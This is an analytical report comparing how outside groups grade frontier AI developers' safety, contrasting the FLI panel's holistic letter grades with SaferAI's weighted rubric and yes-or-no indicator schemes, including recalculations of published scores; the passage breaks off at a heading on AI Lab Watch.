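# Expert panels and fixed rubrics in grading AI developers' safety

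## What is being graded and the schemes that grade it

Several groups outside the AI industry publish grades of how safely AI companies behave. Readers who cannot inspect the companies directly can use these grades, given as letters or percentages, to compare them. Some groups ask a panel of experts to read evidence and assign grades by their own judgment. Others score every company against the same criteria and combine the scores using fixed weights.

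The companies being graded are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The term is loose, and each publisher applies it differently. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Future of Life Institute staff started with a public leaderboard of model capability, then considered continued investment and regional spread. They kept the Chinese company DeepSeek on the list although it had no model in the top ten at the time.

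### Safety frameworks and system cards

Graders rely heavily on two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, divide a typical framework into four components:

- Risk identification: the company describes how its systems could lead to catastrophe, for example by helping someone to make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds for unacceptable risk.
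- Risk assessment: it specifies the tests that would show whether a model has a dangerous capability, and how it will interpret the results.
- Risk mitigation: it lists the safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. There are usually also "red lines", at which it must stop development until it has worked out how to make the system safe.
- Risk governance: it explains how it will hold itself to the policy, for instance through oversight procedures and reports to outsiders.

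"Catastrophic" here means 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung concede is somewhat arbitrary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies usually say when they will run their tests and how they will update their policies.

A grade holds only for the version of a framework that the grader read, because developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that this version paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The third major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a substantial rewrite. Anthropic justified it mainly by arguing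 that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do, not on one of them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

The other document is the system card, or model card, a company's report on one model's capabilities and limitations. A full card would cover roughly what leading companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would report. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divide that commitment into seven items: capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*,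 left cards out of their grading partly because the depth of detail varies, even between models from the same company. They also point out that a card may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a formal commitment to go on doing it.

### Why outsiders grade them

Companies write both kinds of document themselves, and most readers lack the expertise to judge them. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung give five reasons for outsiders to grade frameworks. Grading may expose shortcomings that a company can then fix, as peer review does in science. Companies may improve their frameworks and compete on safety to avoid poor grades and look responsible. Regulators may eventually have to judge frameworks and should start practising. Grades help the public decide how far to trust a company's claims, some of which may be "safety washing", where a company presents its framework as better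 than it is. Finally, writing down criteria helps the industry settle on good practice.

The 2024 forecast about regulators has largely come true. Companies can now show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that obliges them to submit a framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

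The argument from competition is harder to assess. Its proponents say it works best if the grades are public and people view them as legitimate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly score of how much AI companies disclose, provides some evidence. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies for reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the average score fell from 58 to about 41. Part of the fall may come from a change of indicators, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Grading seems able to produce improvement, at least for a while, but it cannot be relied on to preserve it.

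These reasons call for different kinds of grade. A company that wants to repair its framework needs to know which passage fell short and why. A single letter grade doesn't help with that, though it may be all a newspaper reader wants.

### The main rating schemes

This comparison of methods draws mainly on five schemes. The broadest is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection and military use. FLI staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

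AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, also looks at company conduct broadly, with a focus on averting catastrophic risk. The launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, describes a one-person project with no funding or affiliation. Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch and last updated it on 15 September 2025. The announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, says Stein-Perlman did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

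SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, grades only the published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues give the fullest account of its method in a study that scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores predate both the July update and Anthropic's rewritten policy.

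The remaining two schemes have narrower aims than measuring safety as a whole. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about, among other things, their training data, their computing power and the use of their models. A company could score well by being open about poor practices. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, with IBM at 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The White House study by Wang and colleagues is a one-time assessment of whether 16 companies kept the voluntary commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It uses 30 yes-or-no indicators and relies on the companies' own public statements up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

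Much of the spread in results arises because the schemes grade different things. OpenAI has 83% in the White House study, 33% in SaferAI's and a C from the FLI panel, but these grades need not contradict one another because they cover different questions and periods. The schemes also assess different companies. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all four schemes that assess a stated list of companies in their latest full report (FLI, SaferAI, the transparency index and the White House study). Four of FLI's nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) had no full framework for SaferAI to score.

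### Three choices inside "panel versus rubric"

A publisher of safety grades has three decisions to make, although the usual contrast between expert panels and fixed rubrics suggests only one. The first is who judges, which could be outside experts, the publisher's own staff, or an auditor with access to the company. The second is what criteria they use, which could be a few broad headings or a long list of specific requirements. The third is how to combine the parts into an overall grade. The publisher can use a formula that fixes how much each part counts, or graders can weigh everything together without a formula, which is known as holistic judgment.

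The choice of criteria is separable from the choice of judges. The rubric that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung propose has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and they suggest three ways to apply it. Outside researchers could fill it in as a survey. Experts could use it in a Delphi study, where they grade, discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then change their grades. Or an auditor could apply it with access to confidential information and key staff. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a rubric for laws rather than companies, likewise offers one protocol for either an expert panel or a commissioned audit.

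A panel can also work with a formula. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which concerns software vendors and not developer safety, a panel of technologists, developers and business staff rated each vendor from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The total for a vendor *v* was

S_v = w₁s_v,₁ + w₂s_v,₂ + … + w₉s_v,₉

where each *s* is the panel's average score on one dimension and each *w* is that dimension's weight. With every weight set to 1, totals could run from 9 to 90. No member of the panel had to decide how much one dimension mattered against another.

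For the part of its Index that covers safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers assign the scores and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The questions are therefore largely the same as SaferAI's, but the judges and the method of combining scores are different.

| Scheme | Who judges | Against what | How the parts combine |
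|---|---|---|---|
| FLI AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | 37 indicators in six domains | Holistic judgment within a domain, then averages |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI's own researchers | 65 criteria, each with a checklist | Formula: weighted average |
| AI Lab Watch | One person | Actions the author thinks developers should take | Formula: overall percentage |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | The index's research team | 100 disclosure indicators | Formula: points out of 100 |
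| White House commitments study | Two authors, with the whole team settling disagreements | 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments | Formula: share of indicators met |

Among these five, only FLI uses outside experts, and only FLI combines any of its scores by holistic judgment. This makes the methods hard to compare. If the FLI panel and SaferAI disagree about a company, the cause could be the people, the criteria or the arithmetic, and readers cannot tell which from the published grades alone.

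Scoring by formula also requires judgment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage meets a checklist item, particularly when the company's language is vague. Their method divides the judgment into 780 small decisions, one for each pairing of company and criterion, whereas a panellist makes a few large ones. Whether many small judgments are more reliable than a few large ones is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what the grade is for.

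### Five qualities of a grading method

Five qualities bear on the choice between these designs:

- Agreement between graders, or inter-rater reliability, is the degree to which different graders, working separately on the same evidence, give the same scores.
- Reproducibility is whether a different team, following the published method from the start, would reach the same result.
- Openness of reasoning is how far a reader can trace and check the path from the evidence to the grade.
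- The ability to see past paperwork to practice is a matter of validity: whether the score reflects what a company does about safety, and not merely what it writes.
- Resistance to existing opinions is the degree to which a grade stays the same whatever the graders already thought of the company.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the White House study, for example, one commitment concerned watermarking, which means marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Fourteen of the 16 companies received full marks, yet only eight make models that produce sound or images. Wang and colleagues point out that many companies met the indicators vacuously, because they had nothing to mark. Any two graders who give full marks in such cases will agree, but their score is not evidence that those companies watermark well.

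Agreement within a team does not guarantee that another team could reproduce its scores. The researchers refined their criteria as disagreements came up, so the two scorers had shared experience that a new team would lack. They also report that companies often retire documents or bury them in their websites, so a second team starting a year later from the published criteria might not find the same evidence.

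SaferAI's researchers publish quotations and reasoning for every score, so a reader can check almost any step. But they warn that a company may not do what its framework promises, so even when the reasoning is correct, a reader may learn little from the grade about what the company actually does.

Consistency between graders or across topics can even be a warning sign. Graders who share a low opinion of a company may all mark it down, and their agreement will look like reliability. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very high consistency between unrelated dimensions as a sign of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences separate scores. A company that gets nearly the same mark for whistleblower protection, watermarking and security may have earned it, or the graders may have judged the company before scoring each topic.

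## How an expert panel arrives at a grade

Outside experts assign the grades in the AI Safety Index after staff at the Future of Life Institute have chosen the companies and indicators, gathered the evidence and written it up. The staff then average the experts' grades.

### From evidence to grading sheets

An indicator is one specific matter on which the staff gather evidence. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 of them in six domains:

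- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): which tests the company ran on its current flagship model, and whether outsiders tested the model or checked the results.
- Current Harms (9): results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the published policy, under headings that come from SaferAI.
- Existential Safety (4): plans, monitoring and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
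- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure, plus three indicators on whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10): disclosure about models, participation in voluntary schemes, incident reporting and lobbying.

Most of the evidence is public. FLI also emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026, mainly about matters companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and the terms on which outsiders test models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Their replies can give reviewers additional evidence. For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework doesn't explain how employees can report concerns, but the company shared its whistleblowing policy through the survey.

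FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent reviewers about 85 pages of grading sheets the same day. Each indicator has a definition, a reason for including it and a table of facts about the nine companies. Under biological and chemical risk, the entry for Anthropic describes five kinds of test, one of which used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral consist of the words "Not Mentioned". Some of the evidence is numerical, such as benchmark results, but reviewers do not have to score each indicator.

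The sheets also set many indicators beside the relevant law: the EU's code of practice, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Chinese rules and standards. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells reviewers that these legal references are only background and do not "prescribe grading thresholds or function as an official rubric", though a reviewer could easily treat them as a checklist and reward compliance. The law may have influenced the grades anyway. FLI reports that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment, not leadership by the companies.

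### The grading scale

At the end of each domain's sheet, reviewers enter one letter per company. They may add reasons for a grade, and they may explain how they weighted the indicators, but both are optional. The sheets include a separate scale for each domain. These are the scales for Risk Assessment (partly paraphrased) and Current Harms:

| Grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
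| A | Comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests that are valid, repeatable and independently reviewed; "no serious harm potential" | "No meaningful safety failures; strong resilience to adversarial attacks; negligible harm potential" |
| B | Robust, valid tests that draw out the model's abilities well, with "limited external review"; serious harms are well controlled | "Rare moderate failures; high robustness; serious harms well-controlled" |
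| C | Partial tests that are uneven in validity or in drawing out the model's abilities, with "little external input"; serious harms are mostly controlled | "Occasional moderate failures; reasonable robustness; serious harms mostly controlled" |
| D | Fragmented tests with weak validity that draw out the model's abilities poorly, with "no external review"; serious harms are poorly controlled | "Frequent safety failures; weak robustness; serious harms poorly controlled" |
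| F | "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled" | "Widespread failures; minimal or ineffective safeguards; serious harms uncontrolled" |

These are anchored scales, meaning that each point except the plus and minus grades has a written description of what earns it. The scales set an absolute standard and do not rank companies against each other, so in principle every company could fail.

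The grade descriptions still leave much to the reviewers' judgment, because each one covers several things and a company may do well on some and badly on others. Reviewers credited Anthropic with strong tests for several dangerous capabilities but noted that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Its testing fits a B or better, but its lack of outside review fits a C or D, and it received a C+. The scale doesn't specify how much weak outside review should lower the grade of a company with good internal testing.

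An A in Risk Assessment requires the absence of serious harm potential, so it is hard to imagine any frontier developer earning one. Meta's tests, for example, found that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm. If the requirement is taken literally, a company that tests thoroughly and finds such potential cannot get an A.

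### From letters to a score

Not every reviewer grades every domain. FLI assigns them to domains that match their expertise, and its 2026 report does not give the number who graded each one. Within a domain there are no fixed weights, so a reviewer may let one indicator decide the grade or may spread the weight over all of them. FLI converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of its reviewers' grades. Its overall score is the average of the six domain scores:

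overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) / 6

The table below gives the Future of Life Institute's results, together with a recalculation of each overall score from the six published letters.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters | Published score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
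| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 | F |
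| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's letters are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The published score is also higher than the average in every other row, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. If FLI rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, some of the recalculated averages should be too high. Since none are, FLI probably computes the overall score from unrounded domain scores and rounds down when it assigns letters, so a company needs a full 3.0 to get a B.

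The previous edition, Winter 2025, supports this reading. In it, the Future of Life Institute printed the exact domain scores beside the letters, and all 48 domain letters fit the rule of rounding down. For example, Anthropic's 3.18 in Risk Assessment appears as a B, although it is closer to a B+, and Google DeepMind's 2.68 appears as a C+, although it is only 0.02 short of a B-.

The numerical scores are a safer guide than the letter grades, because FLI's practice of rounding down has a large effect on the letters. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine overall grades for 2026 would rise. Anthropic would get a B-, and xAI and DeepSeek would get a D-, leaving Mistral as the only failure. FLI also seems to have used both rules for OpenAI's score of 2.28, which is rounded down to a C in the results table and on FLI's website but rounded to the nearest letter, a C+, in the text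 of the report.

Reviewers have discretion in grading each domain, but the domains are weighted equally, so a reviewer who thinks that Existential Safety is far more important than Information Sharing cannot make it count for more in the total. Based on the exact scores for Winter 2025, counting Existential Safety twice would have left the order of the eight companies unchanged but lowered four overall grades: OpenAI's from C+ to C, Google DeepMind's from C to C-, and Meta's and DeepSeek's from D to D-.

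Weighting the domains equally also gives their indicators unequal influence, because some domains have more indicators than others. If a reviewer weighs all the indicators within a domain equally, each Safety Frameworks indicator accounts for 1/24 of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator for 1/60.

### How the method has changed

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), already had seven reviewers, six domains and the grade-point scale. It covered six companies. Its grading sheets contained 42 indicators, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*.

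By Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute was grading seven companies on 33 indicators, or 34 by its own later count. For Winter 2025 it added an eighth company and replaced two robustness tests, one from the UK's AI Security Institute and one from Cisco, with benchmarks from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It dropped the two tests because they came without a procedure that others could repeat on newer models. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments and its first background material on EU and Chinese rules. In 2026 it added Mistral, US state laws, and indicators on serious incidents and military use.

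In Winter 2025, FLI required at least three reviewers for each domain and published the exact domain scores. The 2026 report does not state such a requirement or give the exact scores.

FLI says it keeps the indicators largely stable so readers can follow companies over time. Anthropic's overall score has barely changed over the last three editions, at 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66, but all six of its domain grades changed between the last two. Its grade fell from B to C+ in Risk Assessment and from A- to B+ in Information Sharing, and rose in the other four domains. Over the same period, the panel lost two members and gained one, and Current Harms gained two indicators, so it is hard to say how much of the change in grades came from Anthropic's conduct.

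### The case for leaving the weights to experts

The Future of Life Institute gives a brief reason for not fixing the weights within a domain: reviewers can emphasise whatever they consider most critical. A full argument would need three premises:

1. Nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance.
2. Experts can tell which facts matter most.
3. Averaging over several experts cancels the errors of each.

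Lists of indicators drawn up in advance go out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added its indicator on this only in 2026. Reviewers can also notice what a list leaves out. In Winter 2025, one reviewer told FLI that no company assesses risks to the climate or the environment, which none of the 35 indicators covered.

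This premise is true, but it gives little support to the conclusion that reviewers should be free to set the weights. FLI's reviewers also work from a list, and discretion over weights only lets them give more or less importance to what is already on it. A fact the staff missed can affect the grade only if a reviewer happens to know it, and the other reviewers may not. A publisher worried about missing facts could revise its list often, as FLI does, and still fix the weights.

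The panel has a better case when it comes to knowing which facts matter. In the 2026 sheets for Current Harms, the models from Google DeepMind and xAI have the same averages on three of the four benchmarks: 0.87 on Stanford's HELM Safety, 0.77 on Stanford's AIR-Bench and 0.57 on TrustLLM. On the fourth, xAI's model does better. Yet Google DeepMind got a C and xAI got an F. Reviewers criticised xAI over the reported mass generation of child sexual abuse material with its Grok chatbot, and they evidently thought this outweighed respectable benchmark results. If all indicators had equal weight, the one for serious incidents would have counted for one-ninth of the domain.

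Reviewers can also use their discretion to correct a lopsided list of indicators by discounting some of them. Three of the four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators reward cooperation with FLI itself, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing its statement on superintelligence.

However, reviewers can know a field well without knowing the right weights. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check whether, say, a published control plan matters more than outside testing, so reviewers get little feedback on their weighting. Some of the choices also depend on values. Letting anyone download a model counts against a company under one Current Harms indicator, because users can remove the safeguards, and in its favour under another, because users can run the model privately. Mistral, which releases its models this way and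 came last in the Index, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the approach penalises open-source work and that its customers can build in the controls they need. Technical expertise helps reviewers estimate both effects, but it does not settle how to weigh privacy against misuse.

Whoever sets the weights of a fixed rubric faces the same difficulty, but chooses them once, for all companies, and can publish them before seeing the results.

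**Cancelling errors.** Averaging works well when reviewers err independently. If a single grade typically misses the right one by an amount σ, the average of *n* grades typically misses by σ/√n, which is 0.38σ for seven reviewers. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is instead

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

With seven reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.76σ, and adding more reviewers could never bring it below 0.71σ. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential and outsiders cannot estimate the real correlation.

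The reviewers share at least one possible source of error, the evidence sheets. For HELM Safety, the sheets list five component scores for Google DeepMind's model, including a 0.00 on a test of social bias. The average in the sheets is 0.87, which leaves out the zero. With it, the average is 0.70. There may be a good reason to leave it out, such as a failed test run, but the sheets give no reason. If leaving it out was a mistake, every reviewer who relied on the average used the same wrong number, and averaging their grades will not remove the error.

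When reviewers agree on the facts but disagree about their importance, averaging their grades can amount to averaging their weights. Suppose one reviewer bases 80% of the Governance grade on whistleblowing and another bases 20% on it. Their average grade is the one a single reviewer would give using a weight of 50%, which neither of them thinks is right. To the extent that reviewers judge in roughly this way, a panel grade has weights as a formula does, but nobody has written them down and they can change whenever a member leaves.

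The Future of Life Institute partly concedes this, listing among the Index's limitations an "inherent tension" between letting experts weight the indicators and keeping the grades consistent across panellists and domains. If one domain had stricter reviewers, all nine companies would score lower there, which would barely change the ranking but would make the domain look worse than the others. FLI calls Existential Safety the industry's weakest domain, and some of that could be due to who graded it, though strictness alone seems unlikely to explain a best grade of D+ and six Fs.

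## How a fixed rubric arrives at a score

The wording of a fixed rubric's criteria mostly determines how much judgment its scorers have to use. They need little to decide whether a company has published a certain document, but scoring a criterion such as "credibility" can take as much judgment as a panel grade does.

### Yes-or-no indicators

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the White House commitments study, a company's score is the share of indicators it meets. Each of the White House study's 30 indicators is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's 83% corresponds to meeting 25 of them. The formula has no explicit weights, but splitting a topic into more indicators effectively gives it more weight.

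The White House researchers' choice of indicators is easy to defend, because a company can hardly object to being tested on its own promises. But it also leaves anything the companies never promised out of the score.

Scorers using yes-or-no indicators have to decide what counts as a disclosure, though not how good it is. If a system card has a single vague sentence on a model's limitations, the scorer can give it full credit, like a card with ten careful pages, or no credit, like a card that leaves the subject out. Neither is quite right, and in a study with 30 indicators the choice changes the total by 3.3 points.

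### SaferAI's criteria and scale

SaferAI avoids this problem by giving partial credit. Stelling and colleagues took SaferAI's 65 criteria from a framework for managing AI risk that SaferAI researchers and others published in 2025. That framework adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company following it would state the most risk it is willing to accept, choose measurable signs that a model is approaching that limit, and decide in advance which safeguards must be in place when each sign appears. If it could not put the safeguards in place, it would pause. Stelling and colleagues call this an aspirational benchmark, so a low score means a company's framework falls short of what they would expect in a high-risk industry, not that it is worse than other AI companies' frameworks.

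Each criterion has a checklist. For the criterion that a company define its risk tolerance at least in words, the checklist requires a clear statement of the maximum acceptable risk in every area the framework covers. The statement could give a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or it could describe a scenario. Of two stricter criteria, one requires probabilities and the other requires both severity and probability in numbers. None of the twelve companies scored above zero on the last.

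Scorers then choose one of seven points on an anchored scale:

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the matter |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information, with signs that the company has begun to think about implementation |
| 50% | Decent information and a structured approach, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
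| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The points are closer together at the ends because the researchers thought telling silence from a bare mention took more precision than separating scores in the middle. They gave only one 100%, to Anthropic, for its commitment on how often it will run its tests.

The rubric uses the same seven descriptions for all 65 criteria and has no rule for converting checklist items into a percentage. If a framework meets two items out of three, the scorer must still decide whether the missing item is an important gap or a minor one.

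Two further rules affect many of the scores. The first gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a risk appears, and outsiders can't do this if the company hasn't committed to those plans. This rule lowered Google DeepMind's score because its framework uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind scored 20% overall, just below Meta's 21%. AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but it gave Meta 5%.

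The second rule gives some companies another way to reach full marks. A company normally earns its score for deployment safeguards by describing them precisely and giving evidence that they are sufficient. It can instead rely on a strong process for outsiders to verify them, and SaferAI uses the higher score. The rule did not change any scores for deployment safeguards or for the security measures that protect a model from theft, because none of the twelve companies scored higher on outside verification than on the normal route.

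One researcher first scored three parts of the rubric (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment), and another scored the fourth, risk governance, so only one person scored each criterion from scratch. Two more researchers then reviewed every score until few disagreements remained, checking that the reason for it was sound and that SaferAI was treating the companies alike. When a company updated its framework during the study, the team rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, which is far more work per page than a panellist could reasonably do for nine companies.

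### One criterion from text to total

Meta's score for publishing its risk models shows how the arithmetic works. A risk model, in this sense, is an account of how an AI system could lead step by step to a particular harm. SaferAI's checklist for this criterion has three items:

- The company has published a risk model for each area of risk, leaving out dangerous details, and has included the models it decided not to prioritise.
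- It gives reasons to think that it made an adequate effort to map every pathway to harm.
- It has published its method, the experts involved and the list of scenarios.

Meta said in its framework that it used "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios pertaining to each of our catastrophic outcomes". It also set out the scenarios, such as an automated attack that compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, and listed the capabilities that would make that attack possible. SaferAI gave this 50%, which on its scale means a structured approach with important gaps, and only xAI scored as high.

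This criterion counts for 40% of the risk modelling score, which counts for 40% of the risk identification score, which counts for 25% of the total. It is therefore worth 4% of the total (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25), and Meta's score of 50% on it adds 2 percentage points to Meta's overall score.

The other two parts of risk modelling are the company's method, for which Meta got 38.75%, and outside review of the models, for which it got 25%. Meta's score for risk modelling is

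0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 38.75 + 0.2 × 25 = 40.5%

Risk identification combines this with Meta's 17.5% for covering known risks and its zero for looking for unknown ones:

0.4 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 40.5 = 23.2%

The four main parts have equal weight, so Meta's total of 21% is the average of its rounded scores of 23%, 27%, 20% and 15%. The detailed scores in the study's appendix give slightly different results for some companies. For Meta, they give 30% for risk analysis and 22% overall.

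### What SaferAI found

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
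| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% | 51% |

G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

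The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It is 51%, nearly three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that companies could do much better without inventing anything. That seems right for governance, where a company can copy a competitor's reporting line or board committee. It is less clear that commitments written for one company's models and organisation would all work together in another.

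The ceiling for risk analysis also appears too low. The published 28% equals OpenAI's score, but OpenAI did not have the best score on every criterion. Combining the best scores in the study's appendix gives about 39% for risk analysis and would raise the overall ceiling to about 54%. Stelling and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that the industry lacks good risk analysis methods. The corrected figure weakens that interpretation, because the gap between the median and the ceiling grows from 11 points to about 22.

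These scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update, and some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. The Future of Life Institute lists newer versions, all from April 2026, for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. When the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June, OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025. The scores are therefore a better guide to OpenAI and xAI than to the other three.

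### Abstract criteria graded A to F

The rubric in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* leaves much more to the grader's judgment. Its seven criteria fall under three headings: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (effectiveness), whether the company will follow it (adherence), and whether outsiders can tell (assurance). Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung add 21 indicators, phrased as questions, to make the criteria more concrete.

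The two criteria for effectiveness are credibility and robustness. For credibility, graders ask whether there is a clear causal account of how the framework would keep risks acceptable, whether evidence supports that account and whether experts find it convincing. For robustness, they ask about safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision. They also consider whether the benefits of extra robustness would outweigh the drawbacks.

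SaferAI's criterion on risk models partly overlaps with the question about causal accounts. But a SaferAI scorer checks whether the company has published its risk models and described how it made them, while a grader using the other rubric must judge whether the reasoning is consistent and the assumptions are reasonable. That judgment requires someone who knows, for example, what actually prevents an amateur from making a biological weapon.

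The grades run from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They depend on how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. The standard is meant to be independent of what companies currently do. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung say the ideal framework might involve training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. Following the same rubric, a grader who believes this could fail every company, while one who doesn't might give several of them a B.

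*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart, and that the need for judgment limits who can grade credibly. Its seven criteria are also unweighted, although they are unlikely to be equally important. Because the rubric contains no examples of good commitments, a company with a poor grade may not learn what to change.

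SaferAI's checklists are partly a response to this last problem. Stelling and colleagues object that a company cannot tell from a criterion such as robustness which practices would satisfy it. They expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on more abstract rubrics too. This is plausible for a nearly empty framework, which would fail both. It is less certain for high-scoring frameworks, because SaferAI gives credit for having a threshold even if it is too high, whereas a grader judging credibility should object.

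### AI Lab Watch

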